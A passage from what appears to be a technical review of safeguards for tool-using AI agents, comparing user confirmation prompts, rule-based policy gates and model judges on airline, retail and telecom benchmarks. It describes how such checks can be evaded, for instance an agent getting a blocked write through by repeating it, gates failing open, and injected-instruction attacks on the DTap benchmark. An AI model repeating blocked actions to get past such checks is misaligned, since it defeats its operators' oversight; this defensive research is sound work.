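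The choice of simulator also affects scores. In *Lost in Simulation*, a GPT-4o agent solved 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. That difference is nearly as large as the gate's effect on the airline tasks. Cuadron and colleagues kept the simulator fixed, so the choice of simulator can't explain their gain, but the gain might have been larger or smaller with a different simulator.

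### How people differ from simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated user with 451 people on all 165 original τ-bench tasks. The agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the 31 simulators tested, with a top success rate of 77.8%. The simulators gave more information at once, were more polite and complained less. When GPT-4o simulated the user, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

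The participants were also role-playing with the task's instructions in front of them. Real customers have no such instructions, so the true gap may be wider.

Zhou and colleagues did not test a confirmation gate, and it isn't obvious what their results mean for one. Agents fail more often with people, so a gate would have more errors to catch, but the person answering may catch fewer of them. After each conversation, the participants judged whether the agent had completed the task. Of the runs that the benchmark scored as failures, they rated 70.6% as successful. Some of this disagreement probably comes from known errors in the benchmark's reference outcomes, but silent failures would also produce it.

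*Lost in Simulation* found that the user caused 62.2% of 45 failed conversations with people, and the agent caused 24.5%. With simulated users, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. Sierra's review of failed airline runs had attributed only 2 to 4% of failures to the simulator. The studies used different tasks and models, and their reviewers may have distinguished user error from agent error differently, so the comparison between people and simulators within *Lost in Simulation* is more reliable than any single percentage. That comparison suggests that a confirmation gate tested on simulators relies on an unusually dependable user.

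The agent also has to understand the user's answer. In the same study, the agent got a detail of an action wrong in 39.0% of tasks with US speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% of tasks with US speakers of Standard American English. This is a particular concern for SABER because it runs an action based on a misread correction without checking it.

Better prompting may not make user simulators more realistic. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a more lifelike persona for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Some of its behavior became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people.

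### Confirmation in commercial agents

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained the model to ask before it finalizes actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Because this behavior is learned rather than enforced by a gate in the harness, the model can fail to ask. In OpenAI's tests, it asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. The company considers this an underestimate because many apparent misses were errors in the test. Among critical actions, the rate was 100.0% for financial transactions and changes to sharing permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

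OpenAI also added a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email and banking, which pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This can show that the user is present, but not that they are reading carefully. Asking too often is also a fault, and OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists unnecessary confirmation requests among the deceptive behaviors it tests for.

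Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

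The 97% doesn't prove that people approve by habit, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

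Anthropic published this study to support replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Part of the decline may have occurred because people who click quickly see more prompts. But even if developers caught dangerous commands three times as often as these testers, they would still miss most of them.

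A confirmation fixes an error only if the user can recognize it from the question, actually reads the question, and gets a correct revision from the model. The share of errors it fixes is therefore

$$p_{\text{recognize}} \times p_{\text{read}} \times p_{\text{revise}}$$

where each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. Suppose users could recognize 60% of the errors and the model revises correctly 90% of the time. A user who reads every question would fix 54% of the errors, and one who reads a fifth of them would fix about 11%. Tests with a simulated user set the middle term close to 1.

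Airline customers may well read more carefully than the testers did, because they face a few questions about their own money, while a developer may face hundreds of prompts a day about shell commands. Anthropic's data offer some support for asking fewer, larger questions: users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may have been about preferences rather than danger, but they do show that people read before answering. But a plan is less precise than a tool call. A passenger who approves "move my trip and charge the difference" has not yet seen which card the agent will use.

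## Checking an action against fixed rules

A company can also enforce its policy without relying on the user. The most direct way is ordinary code that compares each proposed action with the company's rules. Reddy and colleagues define such a *deterministic gate* as a function:

$$g(\text{tool name},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}$$

A deterministic gate always gives the same answer for the same inputs. It calls no model and changes nothing. It reads the same database the agent can read, and it gives a reason for each rejection. When several gates cover a call, the harness runs them in order and stops at the first rejection.

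### The cancellation rule as code

In the airline tasks, a passenger may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class passengers may still cancel, while economy passengers need insurance that covers their reason. Nobody may cancel after flying part of the trip. A gate for this policy could look like this, with the first verdict ending the check:

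```
cancellation_gate(tool, args, db):
    if tool is not "cancel_reservation":      allow
    r = db.reservation(args.reservation_id)
    if r has a flown segment:                 reject "passenger has flown part of the trip"
    if now - r.booking_time <= 24 hours:      allow
    if the airline cancelled a flight in r:   allow
    if r.cabin is "business":                 allow
    if r.insured and the reason is covered:   allow
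    reject "over 24 hours since booking, and no exception applies"
```

Suppose a customer booked an uninsured economy ticket three days ago but tells the agent that she booked it this morning. Based on her claim, the model proposes `cancel_reservation`. Before running the call, the harness passes it to the gate, which finds that the ticket was booked 74 hours ago. No exception applies, so the harness discards the call and returns the reason for the rejection in place of the tool's result. The model can then tell the customer on its next turn why it can't cancel the ticket. The reservation is unchanged, as the benchmark requires.

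The insurance test is weaker than the others. The database shows whether the customer has insurance, but her reason for cancelling comes only from her.

### When the gate itself fails

A gate can crash like any other program. If a reservation record has no booking time, for example, the 24-hour test raises an error and the gate returns no result. Reddy and colleagues' harness *fails open*, meaning it logs the error and runs the call. A crash therefore doesn't block legitimate calls, but it can let a forbidden cancellation through.

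*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) *fails closed*, meaning it denies an action when data is missing or malformed. Yang's AgentTrust sends the action to a person for review if the checker breaks down.

A rule can also fail open without crashing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system in which a prohibition such as "block changes to basic economy tickets" lets a call through if the fare class is missing, while a precondition such as "require the customer's confirmation" blocks the call until the confirmation is on record. Yu, Kim and Choi therefore prefer preconditions for confirmation and authorization.

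Denying actions by default can prevent an agent from completing ordinary tasks. Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD on DTap, a benchmark that attacks agents with malicious instructions, and gave the agent read-only permission. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because many of those tasks required writes. In the telecom part, where ordinary tasks rarely need a write, the agent's success rate stayed at about 75%.

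### From written policy to code

Someone has to turn the policy into rules. *AgentSpec* (2025) provides a small language for this, in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might require the user's confirmation when an agent makes a payment above a certain amount. For *SOTERIA* (2026), He, Desai and colleagues needed only a few hours per benchmark to write the rules as sets of 24 to 41 formulas, with a language model producing the first draft. They still found wrong and missing formulas when they audited their results.

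ToolGuard, a system described in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025), automates more of the process. A language model links passages of the policy to the tools they govern and writes examples of permitted and forbidden calls, which become tests. A model then writes the guard code and revises it until the code passes the tests or the attempts run out.

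With GPT-4o, the linking step found 77% of the relevant passages. On a separate set of 61 hand-written tests, the best guard code passed 82% on average across tools when people had done the linking, and 75% when a model had. Missed passages are more worrying than surplus ones, because a reviewer can easily delete a surplus rule but may not notice a missing one. Yu and colleagues cite a similar imbalance for AgentSpec rules that a language model wrote for robots, which had 95.56% precision but only 70.96% recall. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* page now offers ToolGuard as a ready-made component for agent workflows.

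*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) translates the airline policy into logical constraints. When the agent proposes a call, GPT-4o extracts the relevant facts from the conversation, and the program Z3 checks whether the facts, the call and the policy are consistent. Z3's logic is exact, but its inputs come from a model, so the facts could include a false booking time given by the customer.

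One automatic translation by Winston and colleagues allowed cancellations within 24 hours but didn't forbid later ones. People reading the policy assume that later cancellations are forbidden, but in logic "if A, then B" doesn't determine what happens without A. Z3 permits a call if it can find any way to satisfy the constraints, so it would allow later cancellations too. They fixed such gaps by hand, partly by running the benchmark and repairing what went wrong. With the finished checker, invalid calls fell from about half of all writes to 29%. The agent also made fewer correct writes, and its success rate improved only slightly.

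Yu and colleagues counted the defects in rules that a language model had extracted from the benchmark's policies. Of 79 candidate airline rules, 37% had a structural defect, as did 13% of 53 retail candidates. One retail rule blocked every tool, including the two used for authentication, until the agent had authenticated the customer, so no conversation could have got past it. Other rules required the customer's confirmation for simple lookups or depended on arguments that the tool didn't have.

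Their compiler finds these defects by comparing each rule with the tools' definitions, without using another model. For example, it repairs the authentication rule by exempting the tools that can satisfy it. But a well-formed rule can still be wrong. One telecom policy tells agents to check that a bill is overdue before they request payment, but the compiler produced a rule that forbade requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rules on runs recorded without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

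Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that the checker applies them correctly. The proof doesn't cover whether the rules match the company's policy, so a person still has to check that carefully.

### Gains on the airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues tested hand-written gates on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. Without gates, 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures were silent. They added four gates, which blocked

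- cancellations that the policy forbids;
- baggage changes with the wrong charges;
- changes to the number of passengers; and
- writes to a record that the agent had not yet read.

GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% (from 74 to 105 of 250 runs). In a repeat with new random seeds and 15 runs per task instead of five, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was almost the same in both experiments, at roughly 4 to 21 percentage points. Tripling the number of runs didn't narrow the interval because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 tasks.

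The repeat makes it unlikely that the result came from lucky runs. The gates may still work less well on other tasks, because Reddy and colleagues chose the set of four using the same tasks on which they evaluated it. They also report a gain of 30.0 points on eight tasks picked for this kind of failure, but they rightly treat the full benchmark as the fairer test.

Consistency improved more than average success, with pass^5 rising from 8.0% (four tasks) to 26.0% (13 tasks). One would expect this if the gates block the same mistake every time it comes up.

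A gate can help only if it rejects something, so Reddy and colleagues split the tasks by whether any gate had fired. On the 26 tasks where one had, success rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, from 46.7% to 51.7%, which is within the range of chance. Weighting the two groups by their size gives the overall gain:

$$\frac{26}{50}\times 19.2+\frac{24}{50}\times 5.0\approx 10.0+2.4=12.4$$

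About 2.4 points of the gain therefore came from tasks where the gates did nothing. The gates could plausibly account for closer to 10 points.

With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. It rose from 33.3% to 66.7% on the 18 tasks where the gates fired, but fell by 2.5 points on the rest. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, because Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this experiment and the confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. GPT-5.2 still proposed forbidden writes, and the gates rejected at least one in 43 of 250 runs.

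The clearest success was a task in which the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several settings with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, the gated agent solved it in all 16 runs, while agents without gates solved it at most once in 16. Reminding the model of the rule probably wouldn't have helped here, because the model had the wrong facts. Reminders might have helped with the other failures, but the study did not compare the gates with reminders of the same rules.

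### How often each gate was right

Reddy and colleagues also audited five candidate gates one by one. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution did not contain the rejected write, and as a false block if it did. The last column shows how the success rate changed when they removed that gate from the set of five.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision | Change when removed |
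|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The baggage gate was one of the four gates in the main experiment, although it was wrong 40 times out of 42. It was deterministic, but that only means it gave the same result each time for the same input, not that the result was correct. A false block by the read-before-writing gate is less serious because the agent can look up the record and try again.

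Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 12-point gain to the cancellation gate. The gate's precision supports this, although its 161 rejections are not all independent tests, because an agent can propose the same forbidden cancellation several times. However, removing the gate lowered success by only 2 points, and the drop should be far larger if the gate produced most of the gain. The removal figures are probably mostly noise, since removing the passenger-count gate apparently raised success by 4 points, even though that gate fired only nine times in all the pooled runs and was right each time.

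With GPT-5.2, performance got worse on three tasks where gates fired. A developer would therefore need to audit the rule set again after switching models, since a different model proposes different actions.

### What the agent does after a rejection

In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o-mini, which found no permitted alternative and failed all five runs. Winston and colleagues limited such loops by returning control to the user after three attempts at a new plan.

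The reason given for a rejection may matter as much as the rejection itself. Reddy and colleagues always supplied a reason, so they couldn't separate the two effects. Sankar and colleagues separated them in tests of five small Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Without a gate, the agents solved 72.7% of the tasks. When the gate returned only a notice that the call had not run, they solved 68.9%. When the notice also included the broken rule and a hint, they solved 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the result without a gate.

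The explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents eventually met the missing requirement and carried out 9.1% of the denied actions, up from 5.5%. A low percentage isn't necessarily bad, since many of the denied actions should never happen. The gate also had few forbidden calls to prevent. Agents carried out at least 33 in 1,390 runs without it and none with it.

With SOTERIA, the agent writes a plan before acting that branches on what it will find, and a program checks every branch against the rules. If the gate later blocks a call, the agent can see which permitted steps remain. On the airline tasks, He and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded without breaking a rule 52.0% of the time with no safeguard, 56.0% with AgentSpec's rules and 88.0% with SOTERIA. The cost per task rose from about $0.32 to $0.80. SOTERIA had no violations, but He and colleagues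 counted violations with the same formulas that its gate enforces, so the count would miss any violation the formulas don't cover.

### Permissive and self-enforcing tools

A gate adds nothing if it repeats a check the tool already makes. Reddy and colleagues tested this on eight retail tasks, where the tools reject many forbidden calls. With the gates, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference of three runs in 64. They attribute most of the drop to a bug that made the gates block corrected calls the tools would have accepted.

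On 200 BFCL entries, a gate that checked whether the called function existed never fired, so the difference in success rate (52.5% without it, 51.0% with it) can only be noise. BFCL's tools mostly return errors for bad calls, and its typical failures come from doing steps in the wrong order.

Researchers have since run larger tests in the retail and airline environments. Yu and colleagues tested their compiled rules with Google's open model Gemma 4. In another test, He and colleagues ran AgentSpec's rules with four newer models, once per task, and counted a success only if the agent broke no rule.

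| Study | Agent model | Airline: no gate | Airline: gate | Retail: no gate | Retail: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| He and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0% | 50.0% | 20.2% | 19.3% |
| He and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0% | 36.0% | 34.2% | 32.5% |
| He and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 26.0% | 31.6% | 29.8% |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 56.0% | 46.5% | 37.7% |

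With a gate, four of the five models did better in the airline environment, and all five did worse in retail, some only slightly. Most of the individual differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern matches Reddy and colleagues' explanation.

Retail success rates may understate the gate's benefit, because an agent can skip the required confirmation without losing points. Yu and colleagues checked the executed writes against a separate set of hand-written rules. With the gate, the share that broke a rule fell from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail and from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline environment. The figures without the gate depend on a strict reading of the policy, and they drop to 13.6% in retail and 36.8% in airline if one "yes" can cover several announced changes.

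The airline results have a different weakness because an agent can often pass the tasks without changing anything. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, Yu and colleagues' gate raised airline success from 22.8% to 46.8%, but the agent carried out only 28 writes in 250 runs. At least 89 of its 117 successful runs must therefore have involved no write. A gate that blocked every write would score well on such tasks. At a company where most customers ask for something they are entitled to, false blocks would do more harm, and the same gate could easily lower the success rate.

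Reddy and colleagues found no other benchmark that combines permissive tools, rules that code can check, and requests that tempt agents to break those rules. The closest was WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, but its users rarely ask for anything forbidden. Almost all the evidence that gates raise task success therefore comes from one simulated airline.

### Shell commands and file edits

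Even without a company policy, fixed checks can catch actions that are malformed or aimed at the wrong place. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studies such checks for shell commands and code edits.

The command checker verifies that the shell can parse the command, that the program exists and that the program's help text lists the options used. Althoubi built a test set of 9,930 commands for 482 tools by deliberately breaking valid examples. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and raised false alarms on 10.0% of the valid ones. All the false alarms came from the option check, usually because the help-text parser had missed a real option. The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Althoubi suggests letting these two checks block a command while the option check only issues a warning.

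Four-fifths of the commands in the test set were invalid, far more than a competent agent would produce. If 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, out of 1,000 commands the checker would catch 48 of the 50 invalid ones and raise 95 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong. Many of the errors it catches would also be obvious without it. For example, a shell already reports a missing program, so checking beforehand helps mainly when a line contains several commands and the earlier ones would run before the error appeared.

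Code edits fail silently much more often. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but another edit has meanwhile added a line near the top. The replacement now overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. Althoubi simulated such changes with 640 edits to 224 Python files:

| How the edit identifies its target | Applied correctly after the file changed | Silently applied wrongly |
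|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |

After a one-line shift, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that named a whole function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time even in an unchanged file, because some files contain several functions with the same name. When an edit quotes the old code, the harness can search for the quotation and refuse the edit if it isn't there. Accepting the closest match instead rescues many edits, but the silent error rate is 39% when one edit changes several places at once.

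Althoubi's own method, Robust-Apply, rejects an edit when the match is uncertain. It applies the edit if the quoted code has exactly one match, ignoring spacing if necessary. Otherwise it accepts an approximate match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds that of the runner-up by at least 0.20. In 8,320 trials it made one silent error, but it applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for the closest-match method. After a rejection the agent has to read the file again and write a new edit, which usually takes less work than finding a corrupted file later.

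These failure rates come from constructed errors. Althoubi tested only 42 commands and nine edits written by a real model, and all were valid, so how often agents make such mistakes in practice is still unknown. The method also assumes that an agent may make mistakes but won't try to get around the check. One that tried could cause harm with a valid command, a problem Althoubi leaves to sandboxes, which limit what a command can reach.

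### What fixed rules cannot decide

A rule can use only facts that the harness has in a reliable form. A "yes" in a conversation may not be such a fact, because it could refer to the price, the flight or the whole booking. LEANGUARD requires a record of consent tied to the exact action, but its proof doesn't cover the step that turns conversation into that record. In the experiments, a separate model call performed this step and sometimes got it wrong. Reddy and colleagues likewise exclude policies that need legal interpretation or human judgment.

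An action that the rules permit can also be wrong. If a customer has two cancellable reservations and the agent picks the wrong one, the cancellation gate will allow it. Even a correct verdict applies only to the state the gate read, which may change before the action runs.

Gates that check one call at a time also miss cases like the flight and hotel that together exceeded a budget. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) lists cumulative sums as one of four ways a workflow can break a policy even though every step passes its own check. A rule can enforce a budget if the harness keeps a running total, but someone has to anticipate the problem first.

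Required actions are harder to enforce than forbidden ones. One of He and colleagues' rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The gate can't verify this when the agent proposes the write, because the read hasn't happened yet, so SOTERIA checks for the read in the plan and again at the end of the task.

Tool gates also don't check what the agent tells people. If an agent wrongly promises a refund, for example, there is no tool call for the gate to reject. In DTap's customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that did harm through the text of the reply still succeeded 30.2% of the time with LEANGUARD, compared with 41.0% without it.

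## Having a second model judge an action

Code can check when a customer booked a ticket, but not whether she asked to cancel it or only asked what cancelling would cost. A developer can give such questions to a *judge*, a second model that assesses a proposed action before the harness runs it. These judges assess one action or step at a time, unlike critics that predict whether a whole run will fail.

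### Why the judge needs the conversation

In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) divided τ²-bench's airline policy into 43 requirements and classed 29 of them as impossible to check from the call's arguments alone. Ten of the 29 need only a database lookup, so a gate that reads the database, like Reddy and colleagues', could check them. The other 19 depend on the dialogue, including requirements to offer travel insurance, obtain the reason for a cancellation and get an explicit yes before any write.

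More computation can't make up for a missing conversation. Let H be the history, A the proposed call, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies with the policy. If a guard sees only A and outputs a score between 0 and 1, its average squared error is at least

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(H,A)\,(1-p(H,A))\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p(H,A)\mid A)\big]$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the error added by leaving the history out. Suppose an agent makes the same `book_reservation` call many times. Half the time the user has explicitly said yes, and the other half the agent never asked. With the history, the answer is certain, so the first term is zero. A guard that sees only the call can do no better than answer 50% every time, so the second term is 1/4.

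*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 as both agent and judge. On airline tasks that required a change, the agent succeeded in 43.3% of runs without a judge. When the judge saw the tool calls and results but not the dialogue, the agent failed all 104 runs. Restoring the dialogue raised success to only 26.0%, so a judge with the dialogue and the policy text but no checklist evidently blocked many legitimate changes. Adding a checklist for each tool brought success back to 44.2%.

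### How JevAct works

JevAct, the harness in *Think Before You Act*, divides the checking between code and a judge. Before any customer arrives, Claude Opus 4.6 compiles the policy for each write tool into yes/no questions, a rule that combines the answers, and a function that computes dates, amounts and counts from earlier tool results. The six airline tools have 86 questions, each of which tests a single fact because the judge is poor at arithmetic.

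The rule is necessary because policies contain alternatives. An airline customer may cancel if any one of four conditions holds, which a plain list of requirements can't express. Slightly shortened and with simpler names, the compiled rule for cancellations is:

```
record_read and nothing_flown
and any_condition_holds
and customer_asked
and customer_said_yes
```

The compiler can repair its code once, after seeing which logged calls the code flagged. On held-out airline tasks, this cut the code's false alarms from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct writes. A filter then drops any question that signals a confident violation on more than 10% of a tool's logged calls, on the assumption that real violations are rare. It removed 17 of the 86 airline questions. The assumption looks doubtful, because 101 of 260 labeled airline writes from development runs were wrong. The filter could therefore drop a question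 that correctly catches a common mistake.

At run time, each step has four stages:

1. *Propose.* The agent's model generates a message.
2. *Trigger.* A write call or a hand-off goes to a check, and the harness runs anything else immediately.
3. *Check.* For a write, the code looks for violations in the records, the judge answers the questions, and the rule combines the answers.
4. *Commit or revise.* The harness runs a call that passes. It discards a flagged call and runs the agent's model again with feedback that names the problem.

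The judge is Kev-27B, an open *decision model*. It returns a probability for each answer in a fixed set instead of writing text, and it can answer all the questions about a call in one pass. An answer counts as "no" only if P(yes) is at most 0.05, so uncertain answers don't count against the agent.

Suppose a customer with a business-class ticket asks how much she would get back if she cancelled, and the agent proposes `cancel_reservation`. The code finds no violation, because the policy allows business-class cancellations. But Kev estimates only a 3% probability that she requested the cancellation, so the rule evaluates to false and the harness discards the call. The model then generates a new message with the failed question in its context and, ideally, tells her the refund amount. If Kev had estimated 10%, that question would not have stopped the cancellation.

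### A limited number of revisions

JevAct allows two revisions for a write and one for a hand-off. After the first flag, the agent may submit the same call again if it considers the call correct. After the second, the feedback is an instruction to respond to the customer instead. The next proposal runs without a check. This adds at most two calls to the agent's model, and the agent can still make a call that was wrongly blocked. But a forbidden write also runs if the agent proposes it three times in a row.

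PolicyGuide is more lenient because it intercepts only one unauthorized write, then switches its gate off until the customer's next message. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get around the gate by ignoring the feedback and immediately repeating the write.

By contrast, Claude Code's automatic approval mode stops the model and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic. If no user is present, it ends the process. Either policy might be acceptable for a seat change, but letting the third attempt through defeats the purpose of the gate if the action would delete a production database.

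### Checking whether the agent gave up too soon

JevAct adds a check on hand-offs in τ²-bench's telecom domain, where the typical failure isn't a wrong write. The compiler lists eight types of problem and the steps an agent should try for each. Every step has a question about whether the conversation has settled it. At first, the compiler wrote a question that counted "enable roaming" as settled if the customer was not traveling, and this condition looked true even when nobody had asked about travel. The prompt now includes an instruction that a condition nobody has discussed is not ruled out.

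The judge identifies the customer's problem and looks for steps that are probably required but probably not settled. If it finds any and the problem isn't fixed, the harness sends the agent back with a list of them.

This check makes many errors. In a replay of 609 recorded hand-offs, Kev-27B named 319 of 533 fixes that the agent still needed to make, but also 193 of 245 that the task didn't need. That error rate would be unacceptable for a gate on refunds. In phone support, an unnecessary step may take the customer only a few minutes, while a missed one can leave the phone broken.

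### Results on three benchmarks

The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved in all three runs (pass^3), without and with JevAct, for the six agents tested on every benchmark.

| Agent | Airline | Telecom | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.0% → 46.0% | 11.4% → 17.5% | 38.2% → 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0% → 76.0% | 39.5% → 80.7% | 55.9% → 59.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.0% → 44.0% | 28.1% → 34.2% | 33.6% → 33.8% |
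| gpt-oss-120b | 42.0% → 50.0% | 28.9% → 51.8% | 39.9% → 47.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.0% → 76.0% | 57.9% → 81.6% | 48.1% → 49.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.0% → 66.0% | 53.5% → 68.4% | 41.4% → 45.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 also improved on Telecom, from 19.3% to 31.6%, as did Claude Opus 5.5, from 74.6% to 82.5%. The average gain across the eight agents was 16.9 points. On the airline tasks, four agents improved and two got worse, but most changes amounted to only one or two tasks out of 50.

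BFCL has no written policy, so JevAct uses two generic checks. One flags a state-changing call if the user didn't ask for it and no error message showed it was needed. The other sends the agent back if it ends its turn while a requirement in an error message is still unmet. All nine agents tested improved on pass^3 (success in all three trials), by 0.1 to 9.6 points, but the number of tasks solved at least once fell for five of them. The checks seem to make agents more consistent without reliably helping them solve tasks they couldn't solve before.

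The Telecom gains are the largest but the least reliable. When gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead of GPT-4.1, pass^3 fell by 1.8 points with JevAct (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4). Customers carry out many of the repairs in this domain, so a safeguard that makes the agent keep trying may work only with certain customers. The researchers also revised the hand-off checklist after reviewing results, which makes the test less independent.

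Smaller judges did better than larger ones on Telecom. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass^3 was 94.7% with Kev-9B and 68.4% with Kev-27B. This gap is hard to explain, especially as the two judges agreed on 97.0% of the recorded hand-offs. Perhaps Kev-27B's checks on writes hindered the agent, or chance and differences between runs matter more than is apparent from the averages. Every judge size beat the unguarded agent with this simulator, so it is more certain that a judge helps than how much it helps.

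### How much the judge itself contributes

*Think Before You Act* also took the write gate apart, using GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks. Each configuration ran once per task.

| Configuration | Success rate | Flags per task |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% | – |
| Full gate | 72.0% | 0.38 |
| Code checks only | 68.0% | 0.28 |
| Judge's questions only | 57.1% | 0.29 |
| One revision instead of two | 68.0% | 0.32 |
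| Every write flagged once | 50.0% | 1.00 |

The full gate and the code alone differ by two tasks, which could easily be chance. The last row is a placebo that gives the agent a second attempt at every write, whether or not anything is wrong, and it didn't help. In a larger test with three runs per task and gpt-oss-120b as the customer, the same placebo moved GPT-4.1's pass^3 from 26.0% to 28.0%, while the full gate raised it to 40.0%. So for GPT-4.1, it matters which calls the gate sends back and what the feedback contains.

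The result was different with gpt-oss-120b as the agent. The full gate raised its pass^3 from 32.0% to 42.0%, but flagging every write once, or flagging writes at random at the gate's usual rate, helped just as much, so the second attempt alone could explain the whole gain. A study that compares a judge only with an unguarded agent may therefore attribute to the judge a gain that comes from trying again.

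In replays of the 260 labeled writes, the judge, Kev-27B, flagged 32 of the 101 wrong calls and 2 of the 159 correct ones. Its low threshold keeps false alarms rare but lets most errors through. No threshold would catch every error, because 42 of the wrong calls failed none of the compiled questions. The questions mostly cover the policy, so an agent that books a permitted flight the customer didn't want can pass them all.

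Kev-0.8B, the smallest version, caught none of the 101 wrong calls at the same threshold. But Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 68.7% of airline runs with Kev-0.8B and 68.0% with Kev-27B, compared with about 55% without a gate. Since Kev-0.8B almost never flags a call, the code probably produced most of Haiku's gain.

### Input length and cost

A write check has to include the policy, the conversation and the tool results. Kev's developer validated the two smaller versions only up to 8,192 tokens, and 41% of airline checks were longer than that. On these long inputs, Kev-27B caught 11 of 32 wrong calls and Kev-9B caught 2. On shorter inputs, Kev-9B caught 8 of 69 wrong calls at a threshold of 0.05 and 16 at 0.10, with no false alarms at either threshold. A developer who changes the judge therefore needs to set the threshold again.

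Many systems shorten the input instead. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tests seven judges on a history that keeps only the last few steps and cuts each tool result to 1,000 characters. It describes this shortened history as what judges see in practice. PolicyGuard shortens messages longer than 1,500 characters. If the cut removes the fare or the payment method, the judge has to decide without that information or block the action.

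The judge can be cheap. *Think Before You Act* estimates that Kev-27B costs $0.0017 per airline task, assuming a fully used graphics processor at $2 an hour, while GPT-4.1 in the same role costs $0.0231. The tokens of a GPT-4.1 agent cost about $0.12 per task at list prices, so Kev-27B adds roughly 1% to the cost and a GPT-4.1 judge roughly 19%. Four general-purpose language models tested as judges gave success rates between 67.3% and 72.0%, no better than Kev-27B's 72.0%. On Telecom, the bigger expense is the longer conversation. GPT-4.1's input grew by 28% because the agent continued conversations it would otherwise have given up on.

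### Checking each write or the whole procedure

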